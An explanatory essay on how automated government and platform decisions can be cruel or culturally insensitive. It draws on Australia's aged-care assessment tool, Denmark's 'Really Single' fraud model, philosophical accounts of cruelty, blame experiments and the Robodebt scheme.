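# Cruel and culturally insensitive automated decisions: how they arise and how developers can anticipate them

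## What makes an automated decision cruel or culturally insensitive

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to determine them so fully that staff only pass them on. Governments use it to set benefits, allocate care and flag suspected fraud, and companies use it to remove posts and screen job applicants. Much criticism of these systems concerns mistakes and statistical bias, but some concerns how a decision treats the person who receives it. A decision is cruel if, because of someone's malice or indifference, it causes serious avoidable suffering or lets it continue, though philosophers dispute whether indifference is enough. A decision is culturally insensitive if it applies another culture's norms to people in a way that misreads, demeans or disadvantages them.

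Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much home care the government will fund for an older person, has been called cruel. An assessor visits and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living. The software converts the answers into scores and applies rules that place the person in one of eight funding levels, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains. Clients and providers complained for months that people whose health was getting worse were allocated less care than they needed. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* repeated the words "cruel" and "inhumane" from the national press without saying who first used them.

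A Danish fraud-detection model illustrates cultural insensitivity. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays out pensions and family benefits, uses a model called "Really Single" to check on people who receive extra money because they are single. The model picks out unusual households, and a small home with many residents is likely to count as one. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) relates this to a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter of how older people in Denmark live. In the study, 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority share a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. The model therefore treats a family arrangement that is ordinary in some groups as a warning sign. The agency rejects Amnesty's finding that its models have discrimination built into their design.

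### Rules, scores and language models

The Australian tool uses written rules to add up a person's answers and assign them a level. The health department insists that this is not artificial intelligence, as the Australian aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported, but the label makes little difference to the person assessed. Anyone who has the written rules can work through a case by hand and find the rule that caused the harm, but this advantage is lost if the rules are secret. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department published information about the algorithm in October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could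 use it to reproduce a result.

"Really Single" is a statistical score, which means that developers supply records and a program works out which combinations of features matter. The Danish model repeatedly splits claimants' records by inputs such as the size of the home and the number of people in it, and singles out the claimants who look very different from most. It can single out people who live with grandparents without any rule against doing so, because most people in the comparison group don't. Amnesty obtained a chart of how heavily each input weighs, and two of the heavier ones were a "housing score" and a measure of atypical residents. The agency had blacked out how it constructs them.

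A language model learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. An organisation can use one to make decisions by giving it instructions in ordinary language and a case, such as a reported post, and treating the reply as the verdict. There may be no list of rules to inspect or score to compare with a threshold. The norms in the verdict come from the instructions, the training text and the people who rated the model's earlier answers. The model can also explain its verdict, but even a fluent explanation may not match the process that led to the verdict.

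### From record to review

Whatever the software, a decision about a person usually goes through seven stages: data, categories, score, threshold, consequence, notice and review. Most of them can be seen in the Danish system.

The process starts with data that the agency draws from a population register (addresses, marital status, citizenship) and a buildings register (floor area, rooms, kitchens, bathrooms). One official told Amnesty that there were "a lot of mistakes", more of them in the buildings register, where the details date from construction unless an owner updates them. A family that has turned a loft into two bedrooms can therefore look overcrowded in the data. Harm at this stage comes mostly from errors, but a register can also be insensitive if it has no field for why people live together.

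Cultural insensitivity enters mainly when recorded facts are sorted into categories, because a label such as "single" depends on somebody's idea of what a household is. The agency's guidelines define cohabitation as sharing a household, with its financial and practical advantages, with a person one could marry. They add that two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. A former head of Denmark's citizens' service described to Amnesty a divorced couple, investigated before the agency existed, who lived on different floors of one building. Their three children moved freely between the floors, and the family ate together twice a week and shared an old car. He thought the couple had separate lives and "a very good arrangement", but under the guidelines an official could argue either that they were cohabiting or that they were not.

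Next come the score and the threshold. The model computes a score *s* for each claimant, and the agency opens a case if *s* is at or above some limit *t*. With a lower *t* the agency catches more fraud and investigates more honest people; a higher *t* does the opposite. In 2023, by the agency's own figures for "Really Single", 54 per cent of the cases its control unit opened turned out to be legitimate. If FP is the number of honest claimants investigated and TP the number of cases with real fraud or error, then

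FP / (FP + TP) = 0.54.

The false positive rate, by contrast, is the chance that an honest claimant is investigated. It equals FP / (FP + TN), where TN is the number of honest claimants the agency left alone, and we cannot infer it from the 54 per cent figure. Amnesty says the agency must ensure that false positives do not occur. An imperfect model can meet that demand only by flagging nobody, and Amnesty itself notes that reducing one kind of error risks increasing the other. The agency can, however, choose how many honest people it is prepared to investigate for each fraud it finds. That choice can reflect indifference if whoever sets *t* counts the money recovered but not the distress that investigations cause.

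The distress a score causes depends on the action that follows. The same score could lead to a friendly phone call or a stopped payment, so cruelty enters more easily at this stage than at any earlier one. An official at Dane Age, a Danish organisation for older people, described letters that ask pensioners how much time they spend with a friend, whether the two eat together every day and whether they do practical tasks for each other. She said the pensioners become anxious because they cannot prove that they are *not* a couple, except perhaps with electricity and water bills. One man told Amnesty that his municipality had written to ask whether he and his wife should now count as separated, since they lived at two addresses. They had been married for 46 years, and she was in a nursing home. Amnesty does not show that an algorithm prompted that letter, but a mismatch of addresses is typical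 of the facts that software can detect and cannot interpret.

Notice is what the person learns about the decision. Denmark's Public Administration Act does not require authorities to tell people that an algorithm started the case against them, so they cannot challenge that part of it. Poor notice prolongs the original harm but seldom causes it. The harm lasts longer for people who receive the letter in a language or through a digital channel they cannot use.

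Review is the last chance to undo the harm, and the Australian tool is the clearer example of how it can fail. According to staff emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), funding levels must follow the methods that the rules prescribe. The Ombudsman found that assessors have no authority to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate. This supports the charge of cruelty, because once an assessor has seen the person and reported the problem, the organisation can no longer say that it did not know, and leaving the result in place is a choice. Review can miss insensitivity for a different reason, which is that a reviewer who shares the designers' picture of a normal family will find nothing wrong with the label.

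### Cultural incongruencies

*Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) is a short position paper by three Google researchers on how one culture's norms get into software. During development, culture enters through the training data and the developers' own ideas of what counts as an object, a fact or a goal. During use, people bring their own expectations to the system. A *cultural incongruency* is the breakdown that follows when the assumptions from development conflict with the norms of the place of use. The table gives the five harms listed in the paper. The table's last column goes beyond the paper, because most of the paper's examples are not decisions about a person.

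| Harm | What goes wrong | Example from Prabhakaran and colleagues | As a decision about a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural barriers | The system works less well for some cultures | A virtual assistant performs poorly in some dialects | A benefits office loses a claim because its phone assistant misunderstood the caller (hypothetical) |
| Imposing hegemonic classifications | The developers' categories displace local ones | None beyond the general description | An agency investigates an extended family as a suspicious household |
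| Safety gaps | Safeguards miss dangers specific to a culture | Moderation software misses a local term of abuse | A platform leaves the abuse up after the target reports it |
| Violating cultural values | Output breaks a norm that matters to a community | A language model mixes sacred words with profane ones | No clear case: the offence lies in the text itself |
| Cultural erasure | Output omits, trivialises or simplifies a people's life | An image model draws a mosque when asked to symbolise Islam | No clear case, though later systems can inherit the gap |

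The list shows where to look for harms but contains no measurements, and Prabhakaran and colleagues call measuring such harms an open research question. They also consider only cultures defined by national and regional boundaries. The Danish case is a borderline fit for that definition, since the agency and the families it investigates live in the same country, but the mechanism is the same because one group's household became the standard against which the model compares everyone. They also note that cultures may differ in how they weigh a false positive against a false negative, so even the choice of the threshold *t* can reflect a norm that the people affected do not share.

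### Cultural safety

Teaching developers more about other cultures may not address the main problem. Nurses in New Zealand debated the same remedy for their own profession decades ago, and one side argued that knowledge was not the main thing missing. *Cultural Safety and Nursing Education in Aotearoa and Te Waipounamu* (2002), by the Māori nurse and teacher Irihapeti Ramsden, opens with a question from a first-year Māori student in 1988. The student said her teachers talked about legal, ethical and clinical safety, "but what about Cultural Safety?" Under the standard that grew out of this, the person served judges whether care respects their culture, whatever the provider intended.

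Ramsden compares cultural safety with transcultural nursing, the American nurse Madeleine Leininger's approach, in which nurses learn the beliefs, language needs and health practices of a patient's group. Critics of transcultural nursing say it presents cultures as fixed. Cultural safety, in Ramsden's words, came to be about "nurses, power, prejudice and attitude" rather than the ethnicity of patients. Nurses were to examine their own conditioning and the history that had put them in charge. Ramsden also thought it naive to assume that all Māori grow up alike, an objection that applies to any approach based on a list of facts about a group. She argued that attitudes matter in practice because people whom health workers demean come to distrust the service and avoid it.

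The two approaches would change the Danish model in different ways. A developer who relies on cultural knowledge might add typical household sizes for each ethnic group, so that a Pakistani grandmother no longer looks unusual. Cultural safety would require the agency to first ask her and others like her whether they find the treatment respectful, and they might object to the use of ethnic data as much as to the original score. Ramsden was writing about nurses, who can examine their own attitudes. Because software can't do this, the people who design it, buy it and act on its results would have to examine theirs.

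Pipi Barton (2026), in *An honest kōrero*, argues that very little has changed in Māori health after four decades. This is a serious objection to cultural safety as a training programme. It is a weaker objection to the claim about who should judge, which is separate from whether the standard improves outcomes.

### What accuracy and equal error rates leave out

An automated decision can be cruel or culturally insensitive even when the system that made it is accurate and statistically fair. Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Statistical fairness here means that the system makes mistakes no more often for one group than for another.

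A correct decision might still be cruel, as Danish child benefit shows. Parents receive the full amount only if one of them has lived or worked in Denmark for six of the past ten years. A newly arrived refugee family gets one-sixth of it in the first year, according to Michala Bendixen, who heads Refugees Welcome Denmark. She told Amnesty International that the rule leaves parents less able to provide for their children. The government replies that the benefit is a supplement and that families can still claim basic support, but the European Committee of Social Rights has found the residence requirement excessive. More accurate software would only apply the rule more reliably, so anyone who calls the result cruel is objecting to the law. Accuracy was also a separate question in Australia, where the Ombudsman did not test whether the aged-care tool's results were clinically correct but still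 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

A decision can be culturally insensitive even when its errors fall equally on every group. Suppose the Danish agency adjusted its model until honest claimants of every background were equally likely to get a letter. The agency would still ask in that letter whether two people eat together every day and do practical tasks for each other. In a home where a widowed grandmother cooks for her son-in-law's family, the answer to both is yes, and her ordinary duties would count as evidence of a hidden partner. No one outside the agency knows how unequal the error rates are now, because it refused to give Amnesty the data for a bias test. The claim that "Really Single" flags minority families more often than others is therefore a plausible inference from its design, but the objection to the concept of a household behind it does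 not depend on error rates.

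## Whether a decision that nobody intended can be cruel

A decision can be culturally insensitive by accident, because insensitivity depends on how the decision treats someone, regardless of what anyone intended. Cruelty is harder to separate from motive. People usually call other people cruel, and when they call a software decision cruel, it isn't clear whom they are accusing.

Suppose a benefits agency posts a form to a disabled woman, asking her to confirm that her circumstances haven't changed. She is in hospital and never sees it. After 28 days the agency's software finds no reply on her record and halves her payment. She comes home to rent arrears and a flat she can't afford to heat. The programmers never thought about hospital stays, no official looked at her file, and nobody wanted her to suffer.

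### The argument from intention

The software in this case compares a date with a limit and writes a smaller number into a payment file. It has no feelings about the woman and no aim that her hardship could serve. If cruelty requires either, the software can't be cruel.

The political theorist Judith Shklar, who ranked cruelty as the worst vice, gave two definitions that seem to clear the staff of cruelty as well. One was "the wilful inflicting of physical pain" on someone weaker in order to cause anguish and fear. In the other, a stronger party deliberately inflicts pain, mainly physical but also emotional, to achieve some end. The agency is stronger than the claimant, but nobody there set out to hurt her, so under either definition the cut is at most negligent. *Cruelty* (Schein, 2023) collects dictionary and legal definitions that also tend to require intent, including an American legal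 one that requires "deliberate and malicious infliction" of pain, though Schein thinks they all fall short.

Under Shklar's second definition, the agency could still be cruel even if no official disliked anybody. Suppose it knew that losing half a payment hurts, and chose that figure because fear of the loss makes other claimants return their forms. It would then have deliberately inflicted pain for an end. A critic who accepts this definition would therefore want to know why the agency chose 50 per cent.

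A torturer and a careless administrator deserve different responses, and calling both cruel can hide the difference. That is a good reason to define cruelty narrowly, as requiring a wish to hurt. But philosophers have also used other definitions, some of which don't require that wish.

### Harshness, indifference and routine

In *De Clementia*, his essay on mercy, the Roman philosopher Seneca defined cruelty as "harshness of mind in exacting punishment". In his view, a cruel person has a reason to punish but does so without moderation. He classed enjoyment of torture separately, as savagery, which he thought close to madness. Thomas Aquinas adopted much the same definition of cruelty in the thirteenth century and contrasted it with clemency, the inclination to soften a penalty.

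On this account, the halved payment looks cruel if it is a penalty for the missing form. The agency may have good reason to insist on forms, but the loss is far out of proportion to the lapse. Seneca also wrote that pardoning no one is as cruel as pardoning everyone, and software with no exception for hospital patients leaves no room for pardon. The account fits less well if the agency meant the cut as an adjustment rather than a punishment. Because Seneca and Aquinas located the harshness in a mind or heart, it would belong to whoever wrote the rule.

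Thomas Hobbes came closer to equating cruelty with indifference. He described it as contempt, or "little sense of the calamity of others", and traced it to people's security in their own fortunes. He could not believe that anyone took pleasure in other people's great harms for its own sake. An official on a safe salary who sees the woman's loss only as part of a monthly total fits this description well. But Hobbes also used "cruelty" for hurting people without reason, and the agency would reply that it has a reason for its cuts. It is also hard to say that any particular person at the agency has too little sense of this woman's calamity, because nobody there has heard of it yet.

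The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan separated *sadistic* cruelty, in which a person enjoys another's suffering, from *brutal* cruelty, in which a person feels nothing where pity or mercy is due. Either kind can be active or passive, so a person can be cruel by failing to act. An official who approves the 28-day rule, unmoved by what it will do to people, would be guilty of active brutal cruelty, and one who later learns about the woman and, equally unmoved, leaves her payment halved would be guilty of the passive kind. Causing pain isn't enough for Regan, since dentists also cause pain. The weakness of his test is that it depends on feelings. An official who is sincerely upset by the woman's letter but does nothing would not count as brutal, although she is no better off.

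The philosopher Philip Hallie, who wrote a book on the paradoxes of cruelty, avoided this problem by defining cruelty as "the infliction of ruin, whatever the motives". He recognised indirect cruelties that come from "indifference or distraction", and others that people commit while wanting the best. By this definition, the benefit cut is clearly cruel if it ruins the woman, even in the original story, where nobody knows about her. But a court that rightly orders a ruinous payment would be cruel too. Hallie accepted that some cruelty is necessary, so a person could use his definition to agree that the cut was cruel and still deny that anyone did wrong. Schein's own definition is nearly as broad. It includes harm done through indifference or even with good intent, but it requires a human being who causes the harm or is responsible for the conditions that led to it.

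Collins (1974) gave a sociological explanation of how such harm becomes normal, arguing in *Three faces of cruelty* that modern societies no longer encourage ferocious cruelty but run a growing risk of callousness, which he associated with established bureaucracies. Technology both worsens the consequences and hides them. In *Micro and Macro Sociological Causes of Violent Atrocities* (2013), Collins contrasted public executions in older societies with the modern preference for keeping coercion out of sight. The benefit cut is an undramatic example, since no one at the agency has to see the cold flat. Collins's account helps explain why decent staff might run such a system for years, but it doesn't establish how much they are to blame.

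The claim that cruelty means deliberate harm is therefore too strong. Eighteenth-century writers also applied the word to laws and institutions. Adam Smith called monopolies and some taxes cruel, and Condorcet said the same of governments that neglected education. A defender of Shklar would be wrong to reply that "cruel algorithm" is the same figure of speech as "cruel winter", because people choose the agency's rule, pay for the software and can change both. If the cut is cruel in more than a figurative sense, it must be because of something those people did or failed to do.

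### Who is cruel if the decision is

The software is the least plausible target for an accusation of cruelty, and accusing it may let others escape blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied how people assign blame for real wrongdoing that involved AI. Seeing the AI as humanlike led people to blame it more and the humans involved less. In a statement published in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Joo warned of AI becoming a "moral scapegoat".

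The Path Model of Blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, is a useful guide to judging the people involved. As *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises it, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The model describes how people assign blame, not how they ought to, but both conditions are reasonable to apply here.

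The designers could have prevented this harm by adding an exception for people in hospital. Whether they failed in an obligation depends on how easy the problem was to foresee. Missing a very rare combination of circumstances would be an honest oversight. But many disabled people spend time in hospital, and a team that never asked what happens to claimants who can't answer their post has been careless about the people most likely to be harmed. That carelessness is some evidence of indifference, though it falls well short of what most people would call cruelty.

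A caseworker who takes the woman's phone call, by contrast, knows exactly what has happened but may have no power to restore the money, just as the Australian aged-care assessors cannot replace the tool's result. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator nearest to the system absorbs blame for failures that others could have prevented. The caseworker can still report the problem, and would share the blame if he didn't bother.

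The charge of cruelty is most convincing against officials who keep the system running after a warning. Suppose a hospital social worker writes to the head of payments about the woman and thirty other patients. The head of payments reads the letter, learns that a repair would take four months of programming time, and files the letter away. He can no longer plead ignorance, just as officials could not once assessors had reported problems with the aged-care tool. From then on, patients lose money because he allows it. Australian ministers and officials faced a similar charge over Robodebt, the government's automated debt-recovery scheme.

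Even now the head of payments may not want anyone to suffer. Hobbes's description fits him anyway, and so does Regan's if the letter leaves him unmoved. A defender of the narrow definition would say that he foresees the hardship without intending it, and that this is a different and lesser wrong. But that distinction matters much less when there is an easy alternative, and he could tell staff to restore the payments by hand while the programmers work on the repair.

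Someone who knows that a system is harming people isn't cruel if they have no power to stop it, and someone who does have that power may still have a good reason not to use it. If switching off the software would stop everyone's payments, keeping it on for a few weeks might be the least harmful choice. Ignorance shouldn't always count as an excuse, though. An agency can choose not to find out what happens to people after a cut, for instance by keeping no record of it, and that choice is a sign of indifference.

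It is less clear whether an institution can itself be cruel. If software cannot be cruel because it has no feelings, the same seems to be true of an agency. But an agency has legal duties, receives complaints and can change its rules through its staff, so we can judge its indifference by how it responds to reports of suffering. This matters most when no individual has both the knowledge and the power to prevent harm. For example, a complaints team might know that an automated decision is harming hospital patients, and a software team might be able to help them, but no procedure connects the two teams. The agency then treats the patients as a callous person would, even if nobody on either team is callous. Blaming the institution is less helpful when a particular official knew about the harm and could have acted, because it spreads that person's responsibility over everyone.

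### How people judge machines

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people react differently when a machine causes the harm. They ran eight main experiments with almost 4,000 people. In most of them, participants read about a company that hired hardly any women because its screener marked down women's applications. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others read that it was an algorithm.

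The table gives the main comparisons. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Study and number analysed | What participants rated | Algorithm | Human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 230 people in the US | Screener's prejudice (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.69 |
| 2: 770 people in the US | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
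| 3: 458 people in the US | Outrage at the company after learning of the discrimination (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 | No significant difference |
| 5: 155 technology workers in Norway | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 8: 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

People were less outraged by the algorithm, apparently because they thought it less prejudiced. In Study 2, the difference in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues controlled for how prejudiced each participant thought the screener was. Study 6 tested the explanation more directly by telling some participants who had written the software. Average outrage was 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human screener, when the programmers worked for a company hostile to women, and 4.96 when they worked for a company that treated women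 well. Participants evidently judged the software partly by the motives of the people behind it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The first 240 participants in Study 2 showed no statistically significant difference in outrage, and the team then registered a plan to enlarge the sample to about 800. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely, although the finding remained significant after a statistical correction. Five further studies by the same team also found less outrage at algorithms, with *d* between 0.26 and 0.80. The largest study, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, found the smallest effect and is probably the best guide.

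Study 3 is the most relevant to an agency that hopes to blame its software. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm even before they heard about any discrimination, and afterwards they were at least as angry with that company as with the one that used a person. Participants in Study 8 gave the algorithm's owner a lower rating, which seems to conflict with this result. But they had just read that the legal claim requires discriminatory intent, so they could hardly have done otherwise. All the main studies asked onlookers, so they don't show how a rejected applicant would feel.

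In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) covered a much wider range of harms. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about the same act by either a human or a machine, with 150 to 200 people in each condition. The stories included car accidents, biased hiring and unfair policing. Participants tended to judge the human more harshly in the discrimination stories, though the differences were fairly weak. They judged the machine more harshly in accidents that caused physical harm.

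To explain the pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues modelled how wrong an act seemed (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) it seemed, all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constants, their estimates were

machine: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

human: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI.

In the last term, harm and intention reinforce each other. If an act seems wholly unintended (*I* = 0), raising harm from none to extreme adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's act and 0.182 to that of a human's. If the harm is extreme (*H* = 1), raising intention from none to full adds 0.135 for the machine and 0.350 for the human. People excuse an accident more readily when a human causes it, but they also condemn deliberate harm by a human more strongly.

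This may explain why Bigman and colleagues found *less* outrage at machines. A person who marks women down seems to intend it, unlike a driver who hits someone in a storm. The invented benefit cut is more like the accident, so the model suggests that people would judge the software more harshly than a clerk who made the same cut by mistake. This prediction is tentative because participants rated harm and intention differently depending on whether the actor was a human or a machine, and Hidalgo and colleagues admit that treating the ratings as independent causes is a "heroic assumption". The model also leaves about half of the variation in judgments unexplained, and all the participants lived in one country.

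Later work complicates the comparison. In *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed whoever broke a norm, and it made no difference whether that was a human or an autonomous machine. In one of the paper's studies, more blame for one party meant less for the other. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the AI more responsible for causing the harm if it had chosen the means, but the human more responsible if a human had set both the goal and the means. Software that applies an agency's written rule is closer to the second case, so there is reason to expect people to blame the agency. Neither study directly repeated the earlier experiments, and no other team appears to have published a direct replication of either by late 2026.

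### Indifference after unfair treatment

Blaming machines less may affect how people treat each other afterwards. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) had participants play two games. In the first, either an AI or a human gave them an unfair share of money or tasks. In the second, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who had acted unfairly.

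In the first experiment, with 499 people, 11.7 per cent chose to punish after unfair treatment by an AI, compared with 18.7 per cent after unfair treatment by a human. The researchers ran the next experiment a year before ChatGPT's release and again a year after. The rates were 77.8 per cent for the AI and 87.7 per cent for the human the first time, and 74.2 and 84.4 per cent the second, a gap of about ten percentage points both times. In the last experiment, with 1,004 people and real consequences for the players, the rates were 64.0 and 77.4 per cent. The rates were probably so much higher after the first experiment because the researchers added a fair player, whom participants could reward by punishing the unfair one.

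Participants blamed the AI less than the human, and Zhang and colleagues think this weakened their desire to punish injustice in the second game. But both groups had been treated unfairly, so the gap could also arise because unfairness from a human provokes people to punish. In The Next Web's *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour* (2024), three of the researchers suggest that someone denied a benefit by an AI might become less likely to report a colleague's misconduct. That is possible, but an unfair split of rewards in a game is very different from losing an income.

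### Why the experiments leave the definition open

These experiments are good evidence that perceived motive affects outrage and that people often look beyond a machine to those responsible for it. They don't show whether the benefit cut was cruel, because the researchers asked about outrage, wrongness, blame and liability, and a person can think a decision very wrong without thinking it cruel.

The results also fit both sides of the philosophical dispute. If people are less outraged when they see no bad motive, a follower of Shklar can say that they understand cruelty correctly, while a follower of Hallie can say that they overlook harm done through indifference. The number of people who react each way doesn't show which reaction is right. Hidalgo and colleagues say explicitly that they study how people judge machines, not how people should judge them, and Bigman and colleagues do not call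 the lower outrage irrational.

Experiments could still clarify what people mean by "cruel" if they varied what officials knew. In the hiring stories that Bigman and colleagues used, no manager is warned about the algorithm and keeps using it anyway. An agency has the least excuse when it does this, and the charge of cruelty then depends least on what anyone thinks about the software.

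## Debts and fraud accusations issued by machine

Every benefits agency overpays some people and has a duty to find and recover the money. Software can help by comparing different offices' records. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands relied on such comparisons, or on risk scores, to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for money that many of them did not owe.

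The systems failed in much the same way in all three places. The software found a mismatch between two records, or a claim that looked risky, which was only weak evidence that anything was wrong. The agency then accused the person and left them to disprove the accusation, often with documents several years old. If the person missed the letter or couldn't find the documents, the agency treated them as a debtor and started collecting before it had established that they owed anything.

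Most of the damage comes from reversing the burden of proof. Normally a creditor has to show that a debt exists. If the accused has to show that it doesn't, a failure to reply starts to count as evidence against them, and the system can't distinguish a dishonest person from an honest one who didn't reply because they had moved house.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. The department paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law tied each payment to their earnings in that fortnight. The tax office held figures from employers that covered much longer periods, often a whole year.

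Justice Murphy explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the software used income averaging, dividing the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

An invented case shows how this creates a debt from nothing. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Her job ends, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and lives on a benefit. Suppose she may earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the rules of a particular year.)

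| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None | Full rate |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None | A$0 |
| Reduction the software calculates | None | A$325 |

The software's reduction for each fortnight on benefit is

(800 − 150) × 0.5 = A$325,

and over 13 fortnights the supposed debt comes to 13 × 325 = A$4,225. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

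The debt of A$4,225 would be correct for a man who earned A$800 in every fortnight of the year and claimed the full benefit for the second half without reporting his wages. He and the woman have the same annual income of A$20,800, so the department could not tell them apart using the annual figure alone. It needed another fact, such as the date her job ended.

Sometimes the software had that date. It often averaged income over the period of employment that the employer had given, so if the woman's employer had entered the correct 13 fortnights, the false debt would disappear. But the dates were not always accurate, and even correct dates would not protect someone with irregular shifts who claimed a benefit only in the quiet fortnights. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.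 Averaging is least reliable for these people, and a fortnightly income test exists largely to help them.

Officials used averaging before Robodebt, and it was sometimes lawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that they rarely used it then, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. The average is a good estimate if a person confirms that her pay was steady, but Robodebt used it without that confirmation.

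### How the department removed the checks

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch would examine the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. According to passages from the Royal Commission's report collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department instead began giving people a gross income figure and a period of employment and required them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the department treated the tax data as correct. It expected to complete most cases without staff, and its predicted savings depended on this.

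Some of the income dated from five years earlier. When people declared it, nobody told them that they might need to prove it again. Murphy noted that many struggled to obtain payslips, old bank statements or letters from former employers. The department had the power to demand the same information from employers but had stopped routinely doing so.

The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would raise the debt in the invented case to A$4,647.50. The law required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income before a penalty could be added. The department's lawyers seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something. The Commission called that "an extraordinary assumption", since the average did not even prove the debt.

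People still on benefits had 28 days from the notice to arrange repayments, after which the department automatically withheld part of their income support. It could take money from the tax refunds, wages or savings of people who no longer received benefits, and it generated the vast majority of the notices for these seizures automatically. It also used private debt collectors and could bar debtors from leaving the country. The woman in the example might therefore lose part of the income she was living on before any official looked at her file.

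A Centrelink worker who contacted a journalist in January 2017 alleged that staff could not check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The minister's office dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the department introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

### The people and the money

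The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judges Murphy and Beach (2026) both gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Some of the people who were charged unlawfully did owe money. When officials recalculated their debts from payslips or other proper evidence, some owed as much as the government had already collected. The government had no legal basis to charge any of the 433,000 people on averaged income, but an unknown share of them had been overpaid. That does not excuse the method, because the department could not tell which ones they were.

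Murphy received objections to the first settlement from hundreds of people, and many described serious anxiety, financial hardship and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. Some had contemplated suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that she said he did not owe. The objections can't establish how common these experiences were, since the people worst affected had the most reason to write. But Beach referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the 2026 settlement allows claims from bereaved people who became psychiatrically ill as a result.

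### Warnings before and during the scheme

Before the scheme started, Human Services had evidence that averaging was unreliable. The Attorney-General's Department describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated by hand. That figure doesn't show the size of the differences, which could be as small as a few dollars, but it was still a strong reason not to treat an average as final. A later pilot suggested that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

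In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015, one of the department's officials advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 contained a false assurance that officials would not change how they assessed income. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt.

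The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the plan still involved averaging and that officials had advised it needed new legislation, but when the proposal reached him without that warning, he did not ask why. But in March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that his failure to detect misleading advice did not breach his obligations of honesty and good faith. It also cleared three other people, but found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

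By early 2017, newspapers had reported on wrong debts, welfare groups had written to ministers, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had begun an investigation. In April 2017 the acting Ombudsman reported that the system had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual (quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal*, 2017). He recognised the reversed burden but did not stop the scheme. According to the Royal Commission, the two departments had concealed critical information from his office, including the 2014 legal advice.

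A tribunal that heard appeals against benefit decisions also rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The government neither applied those decisions to everyone nor appealed against them, which would have led a court to settle the question. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

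### The Royal Commission's words on cruelty

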